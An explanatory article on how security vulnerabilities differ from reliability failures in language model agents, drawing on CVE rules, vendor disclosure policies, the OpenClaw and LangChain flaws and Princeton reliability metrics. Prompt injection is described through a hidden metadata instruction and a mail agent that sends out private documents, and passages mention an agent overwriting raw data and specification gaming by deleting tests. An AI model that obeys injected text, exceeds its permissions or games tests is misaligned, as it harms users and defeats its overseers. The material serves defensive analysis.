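# Security Vulnerabilities and Reliability Failures in Language Model Agents

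## Two kinds of failure in an agent system

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it plan, call tools and act over several steps. It can open files, run code, query a database or send a message, then use the result to choose its next step. People who build and study agents sort their failures into two kinds. A reliability failure occurs when an agent fails to do its task correctly on ordinary inputs, with no attacker involved. A security vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data and systems.

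Engineers used the terms "vulnerability" and "reliability failure" long before anyone built an agent on a language model, but people disagree about how broadly "vulnerability" applies to agents. One view is that a vulnerability requires a broken security boundary, which is a limit the system promises to enforce on who or what may read, change or run something. Another view is that unreliable behaviour is itself a security problem. A third is that every flaw belongs in one reporting system.

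### The parts of an agent system

Several parties supply the pieces of an agent, and they may never have dealt with one another.

| Part | What it does | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Turns text into a proposed next step | Model provider: the organisation that trains the model and supplies access to it |
| Framework, interface, tools, permission checks | Assemble the text for the model and carry out the steps it proposes | Tool builder: whoever writes the software around the model |
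| Settings, accounts, permissions | Fix which files and services the agent can reach | Deployer: the organisation or person who sets the agent up and puts it to use |
| Task | Sets the goal | User |
| Outside material: datasets, web pages, messages | Gives the agent something to work on | Anyone able to write to a source that the agent reads |

One organisation can hold several of these roles. A university laboratory is both deployer and user if it buys access to a model, downloads a free framework and runs the agent on its own server. A company that sells a finished agent may be both model provider and tool builder.

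*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for agents, describes a widely used design in which the model works from three bodies of text: the task instructions, the history of earlier actions and their results, and the current observations, such as the contents of a file or the output of a tool. At each step, the framework combines these texts and sends them to the model. If the reply requests a tool, the framework checks the request against the agent's permissions, runs the tool, adds the output to the history and begins the next step.

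This design has two consequences. The model receives both what the user types and the contents of downloaded files as text, and it may not distinguish between them. A mistake at one step also becomes part of the history for the next, so later steps can build on it.

### One wrong label, four causes

Single-cell RNA sequencing measures how active each gene is in each of thousands of individual cells. Software groups cells with similar profiles into clusters, and an analyst names each cluster by looking for marker genes, whose activity is typical of one cell type. Suppose a laboratory asks an agent to name a dozen clusters of blood cells, and it gets one wrong. Its report calls the cells in cluster 7 natural killer cells, but they are cytotoxic T cells. The two types are easy to confuse because both kill infected cells and use much of the same machinery to do it. The CD3 genes, which are active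 in T cells, are among the main clues that tell them apart.

Any of four causes could lie behind that line of the report:

- The model makes a chance error. The table of marker genes is complete and shows active CD3 genes, and the model writes "natural killer cells" anyway. On a second run with the same data it gives the right name.
- Somebody has hidden an instruction in the dataset's metadata, the descriptive fields that travel with the measurements. A comment field tells automated tools to name cluster 7 "natural killer cells", and the model complies.
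- A bug in the tool's code drops genes. The loading function discards any gene that the file lists twice, and this file happens to list the CD3 genes twice. The model reasons sensibly from a table in which T cells look like natural killer cells.
- The deployer gave the agent permission to write to the folder of raw data, although the job needed only reading. At an earlier step the agent saved a filtered table, without the CD3 genes, over the raw file, and it now labels the clusters from what remains.

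The laboratory reads the same three words in every case. Running the agent again would often expose the chance error. It would not expose the bug or the overwritten file, because the CD3 genes would be missing again. With the hidden instruction, the outcome would depend on how consistently the model complies. Overwriting the file also prevents anyone from redoing the analysis unless there is a backup.

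### Hallucination, prompt injection and jailbreak

Discussions of such cases often use three terms. A hallucination is model output that states or relies on something false or absent as if it were real. The agent might justify its label with a marker gene that doesn't appear in the table, for example. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model follows as an instruction, like the comment field above. A jailbreak is a user's input that makes a model produce content its provider trained it to refuse, as when a user obtains a recipe for a dangerous chemical mixture by presenting the request as a safety exercise. The user is trying to get around the model's limits in a jailbreak, but is often the victim of prompt injection.

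Zhang and colleagues treat hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong ones, in which the agent acts on something it has fabricated or misperceived, such as a button that does not exist on a web page. An agent can also go wrong because it lacks domain knowledge, plans poorly or has a history too long for the model to take in. The chance error on cluster 7 would be a hallucination if the model declared the CD3 genes silent, but an ordinary mistake if it registered them and weighed them badly.

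Published classifications divide these failures differently. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists fifteen failure modes and groups them by where in the system they arise, regardless of whether an attacker is involved. Hallucination falls under reasoning. Prompt injection, ambiguous requests and truncated histories fall under input and context, and calls to tools that do not exist fall under system and operation.

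*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) distinguishes adversarial failures, in which a malicious user manipulates what the model reads, from structural failures, which arise on harmless inputs. In one trial, an agent asked to compute an average profit from a spreadsheet file found the correct figure early on but kept issuing the same command until it reached the ten-turn limit. No attacker was involved, and cleaning the inputs would not have helped because nothing was wrong with them. The study used only four tasks and models that newer ones have since replaced, so it is better evidence for the distinction than for how common such loops are.

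*Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (Chaturvedi, Bergerson and Mallick, 2026) defines reliability as factual accuracy and reproducibility, security as protection against malicious or adversarial misuse of scientific knowledge, and safety as the prevention of unintentional physical or biological harm. By these definitions, a mislabelled cluster is a reliability failure unless someone caused it deliberately. But the paper does not apply the definitions consistently, since its catalogue of attacks on deployed models includes invented chemical compounds and misread genomic data, which can occur without an attacker.

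### Fault, error and failure

Some of this confusion comes from using one word for both an event and its cause. Dependability engineering, the study of systems that people can justifiably rely on, distinguishes the two. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three linked terms. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. This wording implies that someone has to decide how far back to trace the cause.

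The gene-dropping bug goes through every stage of the chain. The fault in the loading function can stay dormant for years, as long as no file lists a gene twice. When a file with duplicates arrives, the fault becomes active and produces an error, a table in memory that lacks the CD3 genes. This error is not yet a failure. If the agent could have recognised every cluster's type without those genes, all the labels would have been correct and nobody would have noticed. The failure occurs when the wrong name for cluster 7 reaches the user.

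The chain continues outside the system, because in this scheme one component's failure is a fault for whatever depends on it. When the model returns "natural killer cells" for a table that clearly shows T cells, the model has failed, and its reply is a fault for the agent built around it. If the agent passes the label on, the agent has also failed, and its failure is a fault in any study that relies on the label. Whether the model's reply counts as a failure or a fault therefore depends on where the boundary of the system is drawn.

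Avižienis and colleagues judge correct service by the system's function, meaning what it is meant to do, and not only by the written specification. They accept that this can make failures "subjective and disputable". This matters more for agents than for most programs, since a user who types "label the clusters" has supplied hardly any specification. Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish failures that come with a warning from those that do not. The wrong label on cluster 7 comes without a warning, in a report that looks finished.

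Their classification of faults separates the four causes fairly well. The gene-dropping bug is a non-malicious development fault, and a "solid" one, because anybody with the same file can reproduce it. The chance error is closer to an "elusive" fault, whose triggering conditions nobody can systematically reproduce. Elusive faults are common in both large conventional programs and agents. Vinay cites earlier work in which outputs on multi-step reasoning tasks diverged by more than 20 to 30% between repeated runs. The overbroad permission is a configuration fault, a wrong setting that somebody chose when installing or running the system.

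The hidden-instruction failure requires two faults. The first is external and malicious, because somebody planted the instruction. The second is internal, because the system lets a comment in a data file act as a command. Avižienis and colleagues call a malicious external fault an attack, and they reserve the word vulnerability for an internal fault that enables an external fault to do harm.

The same framework defines reliability as continuity of correct service. It defines security as a composite of confidentiality, integrity and availability, which it summarizes as "the absence of unauthorized access to, or handling of, system state". Reliability therefore depends on whether the service is correct, while security depends on whether those who access or handle the system state have the authority to do so. Integrity applies to both. It generally means the absence of improper alterations,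 but for security, "improper" narrows to "unauthorized".

Overwriting the file was clearly improper, since the laboratory wanted to keep its raw data, but whether it was unauthorised is debatable. The deployer had granted write access, so the operating system allowed the change. No person had approved replacing the raw counts, though, and a laboratory could fairly argue that permission to write does not include permission to destroy data.

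### The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability

Software companies and researchers identify vulnerabilities by their numbers in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue. Several kinds of organisation, many of them suppliers of the affected products, assign the numbers under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). The version in force since 25 August 2026 treats a product's weakness, or several together, as a vulnerability if exploiting it harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. It also describes a vulnerability as "a set of conditions or behaviors" that makes it possible to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. Only a semicolon joins the two parts of the definition, so the second can be read as a restatement of the first or as a separate way to qualify.

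An older, narrower wording on NIST's *Vulnerabilities* page in the US government's National Vulnerability Database refers to a "weakness in the computational logic (e.g., code)" of software and hardware. The change is large for agents, because a model's tendency to obey instructions in a comment field is certainly a behaviour but corresponds to no particular line of code.

Several of the CVE Program's rules are relevant to the cell-labelling example. A condition should not count as a vulnerability if it has no security impact, such as giving an attacker greater access or making a target less available. Insecure default settings should count, especially if their effects are surprising or poorly documented, but a well-documented change that an authorised user makes to the defaults should not. Those who assign CVE numbers may not base their decision solely on the type of technology, and the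 rules list artificial intelligence as one such type. Otherwise, the program relies heavily on the judgment of the assigning organisation.

Under these rules, the overbroad permission may or may not count as a vulnerability. If the tool builder enabled write access to raw data by default without documenting it, the setting looks like an insecure default. If the deployer enabled it contrary to clear documentation, it probably isn't a vulnerability.

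The gene-dropping bug gives nobody access to anything, but a stranger who supplies the data file and knows about the bug can choose which genes disappear by listing them twice. In that case, the bug is arguably an exploitable weakness rather than an ordinary defect, even though the code is the same.

The hidden instruction has a rough precedent. GCVE's *CWE 1427*, a page in a public vulnerability database, describes a weakness in which a product builds its prompts in a way that makes the model fail to distinguish outside input from the developer's directives. One recorded instance, CVE-2024-3303, was published in February 2025. It allowed an attacker to use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, a confidential entry in a project's list of tasks and bugs, from the software-development platform GitLab. That clearly breached confidentiality. The injected sentence on cluster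 7 changes a label but discloses nothing, so the case for calling it a security failure depends on integrity and on what implicit policy, if any, the laboratory's agent had.

The remaining case is the chance error, which corrupts a result. One can call the model's unreliability a weakness in a product, but the wording leaves open whether that weakness can be exploited and whether a wrong label harms integrity in the security sense when no one has done anything unauthorised.

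### Average case and worst case

There is a mathematical difference between the two kinds of failure, and it does not depend on anyone's definitions. Write e(x) for the probability that the agent goes wrong on input x, and D(x) for the share of ordinary use that x makes up. The usual measure of unreliability is the average error rate over ordinary use:

average error = sum over all x of D(x) × e(x)

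A security analyst cares about a different quantity, the largest error probability on any input that an attacker is able to supply:

worst-case error = maximum of e(x) over the attacker's possible inputs

One agent can be more reliable than another and still have a higher worst-case error. For example, an agent that handles 1,000 equally common datasets and always fails on exactly one of them has an average error of 0.1%. Most users will never see it fail, but an attacker who knows which dataset it fails on, and can submit it, succeeds every time, so its worst-case error is 100%. A second agent that fails 5% of the time on every dataset has an average error fifty times higher, but its worst-case error is also 5%, and an attacker who knows its weaknesses gains nothing by choosing one dataset over another.

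An attacker may also use inputs that almost never occur in ordinary use. Hardly any genuine dataset, for example, has a comment field containing orders for automated tools. Such inputs barely affect the average error rate, so a laboratory could test its agent on a very large collection of ordinary datasets, find an excellent error rate, and learn almost nothing about how the agent would handle the hidden instruction.

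Attackers do not always know the bad input in advance, and a given attack may work only some of the time. They can try again, however. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a single attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.5%, the chance of at least one success is about 5% in ten attempts, 39% in a hundred, and 92% in five hundred.

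The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is a strong assumption. If the model reacts to a given text in the same way every time, an attacker gains nothing by repeating it. An attacker who learns from each refusal and rewrites the text will probably do better than the formula predicts. The deployer has some control over k, because locking an account after ten suspicious requests limits the attacker to ten attempts.

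The same formula applies when nobody is attacking the laboratory. If an agent mislabels each cluster with an independent probability of 0.5%, a project with 100 clusters has a 39% chance of containing at least one wrong label. On average, however, 99.5 of the 100 labels are still correct, and nobody chooses which ones are wrong. An attacker needs only one success and can discard failed attempts, provided that they take little effort and nobody is monitoring for them. Someone who can resubmit a dataset and keep the run that suits them can even exploit chance errors with no known trigger.

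## The view that a vulnerability requires a broken security boundary

Several organisations that build agent software have published the rules they use to decide whether a security report describes something to repair. The rules differ in detail, but under all of them a report describes a vulnerability only if something got past a limit that the software was supposed to enforce. On this view, an agent that gives a wrong or harmful answer without getting past such a limit may have failed badly, but the software around the model has no security defect.

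### Open WebUI's test

*LLM Output Unpredictability*, a page in Open WebUI's documentation, states this rule plainly. Open WebUI is a web interface that organisations install on their own servers to give staff access to language models and tools. Its maintainers reject reports whose only impact is the model's output, or in which someone only prompted the model to misuse a capability it already had. The rule covers hallucinated facts, jailbreaks and prompt injections, so it excludes some deliberate attacks as well as ordinary mistakes. A report is in scope when crafted input reaches a flaw in Open WebUI's own code or controls, for example by bypassing a permission check.

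Open WebUI's *Agentic Application Risks* applies this view to agents: "The test is where the defect lives, not who triggered it." If a tool works as designed and the agent uses it harmfully, the maintainers call this agentic risk and close the report, however serious the harm. They do count it as a vulnerability if a built-in tool lacks an access check and an agent reaches somebody's data through it.

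The general definition in Open WebUI's *Security Policy* adds that a vulnerability must harm someone other than the person reporting it. The harm must be to confidentiality, integrity, availability, authenticity or non-repudiation (the ability to prove who did what). The policy calls these five properties "security boundaries", although the limits the software enforces are its permission checks and the isolation between users.

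If the laboratory with the mislabelled cluster 7 had run its agent in Open WebUI with the built-in tools, the maintainers would probably treat the four possible causes as follows.

| Cause of the wrong label | Likely decision | What would change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Chance error by the model | Not a vulnerability | Nothing, as long as the only result is a wrong label |
| Instruction hidden in the metadata | Not a vulnerability, because the only result is again a wrong label | The instruction takes the agent past a permission check and into another user's files |
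| Tool that drops duplicate genes | Ordinary bug | A reporter shows that an outsider can use the bug to corrupt someone else's data |
| Raw data overwritten | Not a vulnerability, because the deployer had granted write access | The deployer had allowed only reading, and the tool wrote to the file anyway |

### How other builders draw the line

OpenClaw is an agent platform that people run on their own machines. Its agents can execute commands, edit files and send messages through services such as WhatsApp and Slack. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* assumes that each gateway, the central program that connects users to agents, serves one person or a team whose members trust one another. Everyone who can message an agent shares its authority to use its tools. The maintainers therefore close reports that one team member can access another's sessions through the shared agent, and they advise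 people who do not trust each other to run separate gateways. They also close reports of prompt injection unless it bypasses a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox, which is a restricted environment for running code.

LangChain makes open-source frameworks that developers use to build their own agents. Its disclosure policy, launched in July 2026, covers prompt injection only when it is used to exploit a vulnerability in a framework's code. LangChain says this is because the frameworks "are not designed to protect against a model being manipulated through its inputs".

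Microsoft grades prompt injection by its effect. If an injection lets an attacker take another user's data or perform privileged actions as that user, Microsoft rates it Critical when the victim doesn't have to do anything and Important when the victim has to click on something. Microsoft's table has no severity rating for an injection that only influences the output, and the company assesses harmful content separately. Microsoft does not count extracting a service's system prompt (the standing instructions its builder gives the model) as a vulnerability.

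Google (2023) made a similar distinction when deciding which findings in its AI products could earn researchers a reward. Jailbreaks and hallucinations in a researcher's own session were out of scope. A prompt injection was in scope if the victim could not see it and it changed the victim's account. Injections into a tool were also in scope if someone used the tool's response to make decisions that directly affected victims. That last category is broader than anything in Open WebUI's rules. It might have covered the hidden instruction on cluster 7 if the tool had been Google's and a clinician had relied on the label to treat a patient.

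Google's *How we're securing the AI frontier* announced a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the program excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, though Google still encourages researchers to report them. SecurityWeek describes the excluded items as content-related, so the exclusion may still depend on an attack's effect, as it did in 2023, and the program may cover an injection that alters a victim's account.

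These policies can classify the same event differently. For example, an agent that manages someone's mail might read a message from a stranger, follow an instruction hidden in the text and send the stranger a private document. The owner had given the agent access to the documents and permission to send mail. Under Open WebUI's test, this is not a vulnerability, because every permission check worked and the agent stayed within its privileges. It is Critical under Microsoft's table, because an attacker has taken another user's data without any action by the victim.

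Open WebUI and Microsoft would both say that they look for a broken security boundary, but Open WebUI looks for a defective check, while Microsoft looks for harm to a user. This may be because Microsoft operates many finished services and can change any part of them, whereas Open WebUI supplies software that surrounds a model someone else has trained.

### The argument in steps

The case for the stricter version, Open WebUI's, rests on what a vulnerability report is for. It runs roughly like this:

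1. Software promises to enforce certain limits. One user cannot read another's files, for instance, and an agent cannot do anything that its user could not do.
2. A vulnerability report shows that something breaches one of those limits. Open WebUI requires every reporter to demonstrate exactly which boundary the attack crosses and how.
3. The maintainers then change the code so that the breach no longer works, and they publish an advisory that tells administrators which version contains the repair.
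4. A wrong answer within granted permissions breaches no promise that the software made, and no change to the software would prevent it. A vulnerability report is therefore the wrong instrument.

The argument is fairly strong for chance errors. Every current language model has some chance of going wrong on some input. If that alone made a product vulnerable, every version of every agent would be vulnerable, and a CVE entry could never list a safe version. Administrators use these entries to decide what to update, so an entry that always applied to everything would not help them. It is also easier to agree on whether a permission check is defective, because two engineers with the code and documentation can usually establish whether it did what it should, whereas two biologists may disagree about whether a cell label is wrong.

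Steps 1 and 3 are more open to dispute. The CVE Program's definition covers implicit policies, and a laboratory could reasonably expect that its agent will not take orders from a comment in a data file, even without a guarantee in any manual. The definition also does not require that anyone be able to fix the weakness. Open WebUI's argument that no patch to its code can make a model's output safe is a good reason not to send the report to Open WebUI, but it does not show that the system has no exploitable weakness.

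### Why an exclusion needs a reason

Rules of this kind are older than agents. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool and library for transferring data over networks, list 19 kinds of problem that they normally do not treat as vulnerabilities, with reasons for nearly all of them. They exclude small memory leaks, where a program gradually holds more memory than it needs, because any application that runs for a long time must already cope with growing memory use. They also exclude attacks that depend on tricking a user into running a specially written curl command, because an attacker who can do that could get the user to run something far worse.

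Readers can use these explanations to work out where each exclusion stops. Applications can cope with a small leak, but a large one, or a small one that exposes sensitive information, may still be a security problem. A transfer that never ends is normally not a vulnerability because applications already need countermeasures against stalled connections, but one that bypasses the usual ones might be. Reasons also help with cases that nobody listed. OpenClaw treats anyone who can modify the files on the gateway's host machine as a trusted operator, and its reasoning is much the same as curl's, because someone with that much control does not need a flaw in the software.

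A third-party copy of the security file from OpenClaw release 2026.2.22 lists "Prompt injection attacks" as out of scope, without conditions. Read literally, this would exclude a missing permission check whenever an attacker used an injected instruction to reach it. The later wording avoids this problem by excluding only reports that involve no bypass.

The curl maintainers guarantee secure behaviour only when developers use the library as documented. A developer who follows the documentation and still loses a protection guaranteed in it therefore has a stronger complaint than one who ignores it. The broken guarantee has to concern security, however. If the laboratory's agent listed genes out of alphabetical order, contrary to its manual, that would be an ordinary bug. But if the agent overwrote a file in the raw-data folder when the manual guaranteed that it could not write there, the laboratory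 would have lost a safeguard that it may have relied on when deciding how often to make backups.

### OpenClaw's configuration guard

OpenClaw gives an agent a tool for changing some of the gateway's settings. Other settings are reserved for the operator, the person in charge of the installation, and a guard in the code is supposed to stop the model from changing them. Until April 2026, the guard blocked changes to the settings on a denylist and allowed changes to all others.

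The denylist was incomplete, so the guard failed to protect the settings for the sandbox, plugins and gateway authentication, among others. OSV's *Gateway Config Mutation Guard Bypass via Agent Tool Access* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, records the gap as CVE-2026-45001. GitLab's *Agent gateway config mutations could change protected operator settings* (2026) calls it a "model-to-operator guard bypass" and rates it medium severity. OpenClaw's developers closed this gap in version 2026.4.20 but kept the denylist.

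OSV's *Unsafe Config Mutation via Gateway Tool Denylist Bypass* (2026) lists more unprotected settings, found soon afterward, under a separate number, CVE-2026-45006. The corresponding advisory, OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), explains that developers maintained the denylist by hand and that it had not kept up as the configuration grew. In version 2026.4.23 they replaced it with an allowlist, which lets an agent change only a few named settings.

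Simple set notation shows why this is a better repair than a longer denylist. Let S be the set of all settings, D the denylist and A the allowlist. The agent can change:

- with a denylist, every setting in S that is not in D
- with an allowlist, only the settings in A

Suppose a developer adds a new setting to S and forgets to update either list. The denylist would let the agent change the new setting immediately, creating a security hole, while the allowlist would block the change, which is at worst an inconvenience.

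The maintainers rated this second flaw high, even though only an agent with access to an owner-only tool could reach it. They reasoned that "the model/agent is not a trusted principal", meaning that the system should not grant the model authority of its own, and that the guard was the explicit boundary between model and operator. The case fits Open WebUI's test well. Either a prompt injection or a hallucination could lead the model to request a forbidden change. The guard should have refused the request in both cases, and the repair did not make the model harder to fool.

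### LangChain's serialization flaw

The flaw in LangChain, CVE-2025-68664, involved serialization, which converts a program's objects into text so that the program can store them and rebuild them later. LangChain marks its own objects in that text with a reserved key, "lc". Ordinary data can contain the same key, so the code that writes the text has to escape it, which means marking it as plain data. GitHub's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025) reports that two functions did not do this. When the program read the text back, it could treat outside data as a LangChain object and rebuild it. Under the default settings of the time, this could expose secrets that the program held, such as access keys.

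The reserved key usually arrived in a language model's response, in certain fields that an attacker could influence through prompt injection. LangChain's error was treating that response as trusted structured data, so the model did not have to malfunction in any way that LangChain had promised to prevent. MITRE's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) attributes the vulnerability to the same missing escape and lists 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 as the fixed versions.

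LangChain's developers also tightened the defaults. The loading functions now rebuild only objects on an approved list, read secrets from the program's environment only if a developer enables this, and block by default a kind of template that can run code. Each change limits the harm from the next similar mistake. No comparable repair exists for the comment field that renames cluster 7, because the laboratory wants the model to read comments and has no reliable way to separate a useful remark from a command.

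### A builder that promises little

One objection to this view is that builders choose their own promises. Suppose two companies sell agents with identical code that deletes files without asking. One company promises in its manual that the agent will ask first, and the other warns that it will not. On this view, the same deletion is a vulnerability in the first product and expected behaviour in the second, although customers of both companies lose just as many files. A product can therefore have few vulnerabilities because it is well built or because its builder promised little.

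OpenClaw, for example, allows agents to run commands on the host machine without approval by default when there is a single trusted operator. Its documentation calls this "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". This default may also weaken the configuration guard, because an agent that can run any command on the gateway's machine could presumably edit the configuration file directly, without using the guarded tool. The maintainers would count a flaw in the guard as a vulnerability, but not direct editing of the file, unless the operator had blocked it with a sandbox or an approval rule.

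OpenClaw's published promises have also been inconsistent. Its trust site included the sentence "Nothing is out of scope" until at least 30 May 2026, while under the project's documentation, injection-only reports were still to be closed as of 8 September. The two can be partly reconciled, because the sentence introduces a list of products and services, such as the mobile apps and the skills marketplace. It probably means that no component is exempt from the security programme, and need not mean that every kind of finding is a vulnerability. But the same site lists prompt injection first among the risks its threat model covers, so a researcher could reasonably expect a report on it to count.

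The two sources also contradict each other about unlisted commands. According to the trust site, OpenClaw denies them by default and asks the user for approval, but according to the documentation, it allows them without asking. The default may have changed between the two dates, but an operator who had read only the trust site would expect a protection that the software no longer provided. Because the builder has published conflicting promises, it is hard to say whether running a command without approval counts as a broken promise. The CVE Program's rule on insecure defaults gives some support to an operator who relied on the trust site.

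Builders also claim the authority to interpret their own promises. Open WebUI maintains that, under the CVE Program's rules, the vendor decides whether a report describes a vulnerability in its product. If another organisation assigns a CVE number to a report that the maintainers have closed as out of scope, and the record does not reflect their decision, they ask the CVE Program to reject the entry and list it publicly. But they cannot stop outsiders from assigning numbers. In October 2026 VulnCheck, a company authorised to assign CVE numbers, published its own records for 19 vulnerabilities that Open WebUI had announced in late September. Both sides agreed that the 19 flaws were real, but they disputed credit, accuracy and the right to issue the records.

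Those 19 advisories also suggest that a builder using a narrow definition still has vulnerabilities to report. OpenClaw provides stronger evidence. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) counted 470 security advisories filed against the project between 31 January and 15 April 2026. The paper placed 121 in the gateway's connections and 119 in the channels that receive outside messages. Only 11 concerned the agent's context window, the text that the model works from. That low figure is weak evidence of how often attackers manipulate models, because a project that closes injection-only reports will publish few advisories about them.

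### The builders' reply

Builders answer that they promise only what code can enforce, and that a broader promise would mislead the people who rely on it. A deployer who believes an agent will always ignore hidden instructions is more likely to connect it to confidential records than one who expects it to be fooled eventually. LangChain tells developers to assume that a model may do anything its credentials permit. If a database password permits deletion, developers should expect the model to delete data at some point, and they should consider a read-only password and a sandbox. OpenClaw assumes that someone can manipulate the model, so it recommends deciding first who may talk to the agent, then where it may act, and only then thinking about the model.

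Defenders of this view can add that organizations can still handle reports they rule out of scope. Open WebUI accepts private reports of problems that fall short of its definition but would be dangerous to publish, and its maintainers act on them without requesting a CVE number. In 2023 Google directed complaints about hallucinations and jailbreaks to a separate reporting channel. Maintainers can also read only so many reports. Open WebUI receives so many that it warns people to expect a wait of several weeks, and a report of a missing permission check would wait even longer if people also reported every wrong answer from a model as a vulnerability.

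This advice would have helped with the overwritten raw data. If the laboratory had given its agent a read-only account, the agent could not have replaced the file, either by mistake or on an attacker's instruction. The advice helps much less with the wrong label, because an agent that names cell clusters must be able to read the measurements and write a report. Even if the laboratory removed every other permission and ran the agent in a sealed sandbox with every control working perfectly, the report could still call the T cells in cluster 7 natural killer cells.

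## The view that unreliable behaviour is itself a security problem

An agent that mislabels a cell cluster while every permission check works has no vulnerability under the rules of Open WebUI and similar builders. Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor, Peter Kirgis, Mihir Kshirsagar and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University think security guidance should cover such failures anyway. Their March 2026 submission to the US government, *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, includes the heading "Unreliable behavior is a security vulnerability, even absent adversaries". They want official guidelines for agents to include tests of reliability as well as tests against attack.

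### CAISI's third category of risk

The submission went to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that evaluates AI systems and writes technical guidelines. In January 2026 CAISI had asked for comments on the security of agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) set aside familiar software flaws, such as faulty log-in checks, and listed three kinds of risk that come from having a trained model inside the agent:

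- attacks on the model, either through its training data or through what it reads while working, as in prompt injection
- backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that somebody deliberately builds into a model
- the risk that a model nobody has tampered with may still behave in ways that threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability

The third category involves no attacker. CAISI's examples were models that pursue misaligned objectives, including through specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of an instruction while defeating its purpose. An agent told to make a program pass all its tests might delete the tests. The Princeton researchers extend the category to agents whose objectives are not misaligned. In their view, an agent can threaten the same three properties just by behaving differently from one run to the next.

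The researchers go further than CAISI by arguing that poor reliability makes agents less secure. CAISI warned in its request of the reverse effect, that poor security may make agents less reliable. It also called its third category a risk, which is a broader term than vulnerability.

The researchers expected most other responses to concentrate on attacks and backdoors, and attacks did dominate. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, reviewed more than 80 comments and found that the consensus top threat was indirect prompt injection, where the instruction is hidden in material the agent reads. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) wrote CAISI's own summary, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, published in May 2026. They report wide agreement that agents bring new security threats, that these threats hold back adoption,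 and that existing cybersecurity practices need adapting. In their abstract, they neither accept nor reject the idea that unreliable behaviour is a vulnerability.

### How the researchers measured reliability

The evidence comes from a study by most of the same people. The version the submission drew on covered 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. The later conference version, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), covers 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

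The study used two benchmarks, τ-bench and GAIA. In τ-bench, the agent works as an airline's customer service representative, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings or issuing refunds in a database. The study also used 165 GAIA questions, which require the agent to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. The researchers ran each task five times under the same conditions. They then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, with changed data formats and with artificial faults such as time-outs. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, and they had another language model check the record of the run for broken rules.

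They turned the results into twelve metrics, each between 0 and 1, and grouped them under four dimensions.

Consistency is about whether the agent behaves in the same way when nothing has changed. If p is the share of a task's runs in which the agent succeeds, then

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. An agent that fails every run of every task therefore gets a perfect score. The researchers designed the score this way to separate consistency from accuracy. Other consistency metrics compare the actions the agent takes, their order and their cost.

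Robustness is about how well the agent copes when conditions change. One of its three metrics is

prompt robustness = accuracy on reworded instructions ÷ accuracy on the original ones, up to a maximum of 1

An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when users type casually, with abbreviations and small typos, scores 0.75.

Predictability is about whether the agent can tell when it is likely to fail. Let c be its stated confidence on a task, and let y be 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. The main score is

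predictability = 1 − average over all tasks of (c − y)²

An agent that is 90% confident scores 0.99 on a task it gets right and 0.19 on one it gets wrong. The researchers also measure calibration, meaning whether an agent that reports 80% confidence succeeds 80% of the time, and discrimination, meaning whether its confidence is higher on successes than on failures. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from its confidence which results to check.

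Safety, in the narrow sense used here, combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how bad the consequences are:

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of violations)

Severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The overall reliability score is the average of the three dimensions other than safety. The researchers leave safety out because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

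### Accuracy has risen faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily across models released over about two years, while overall reliability improved only a little. The improvement was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, whose tasks are more open-ended. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways. Most agents recovered well from time-outs and malformed data, but several did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Calibration improved in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than their predecessors.

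Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an online dashboard, lists scores for individual models. Two of its pages, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, allow a comparison between OpenAI models released in December 2025 and April 2026.

| Score on τ-bench | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
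| Prompt robustness | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Calibration | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Safety | 0.968 | 0.962 |
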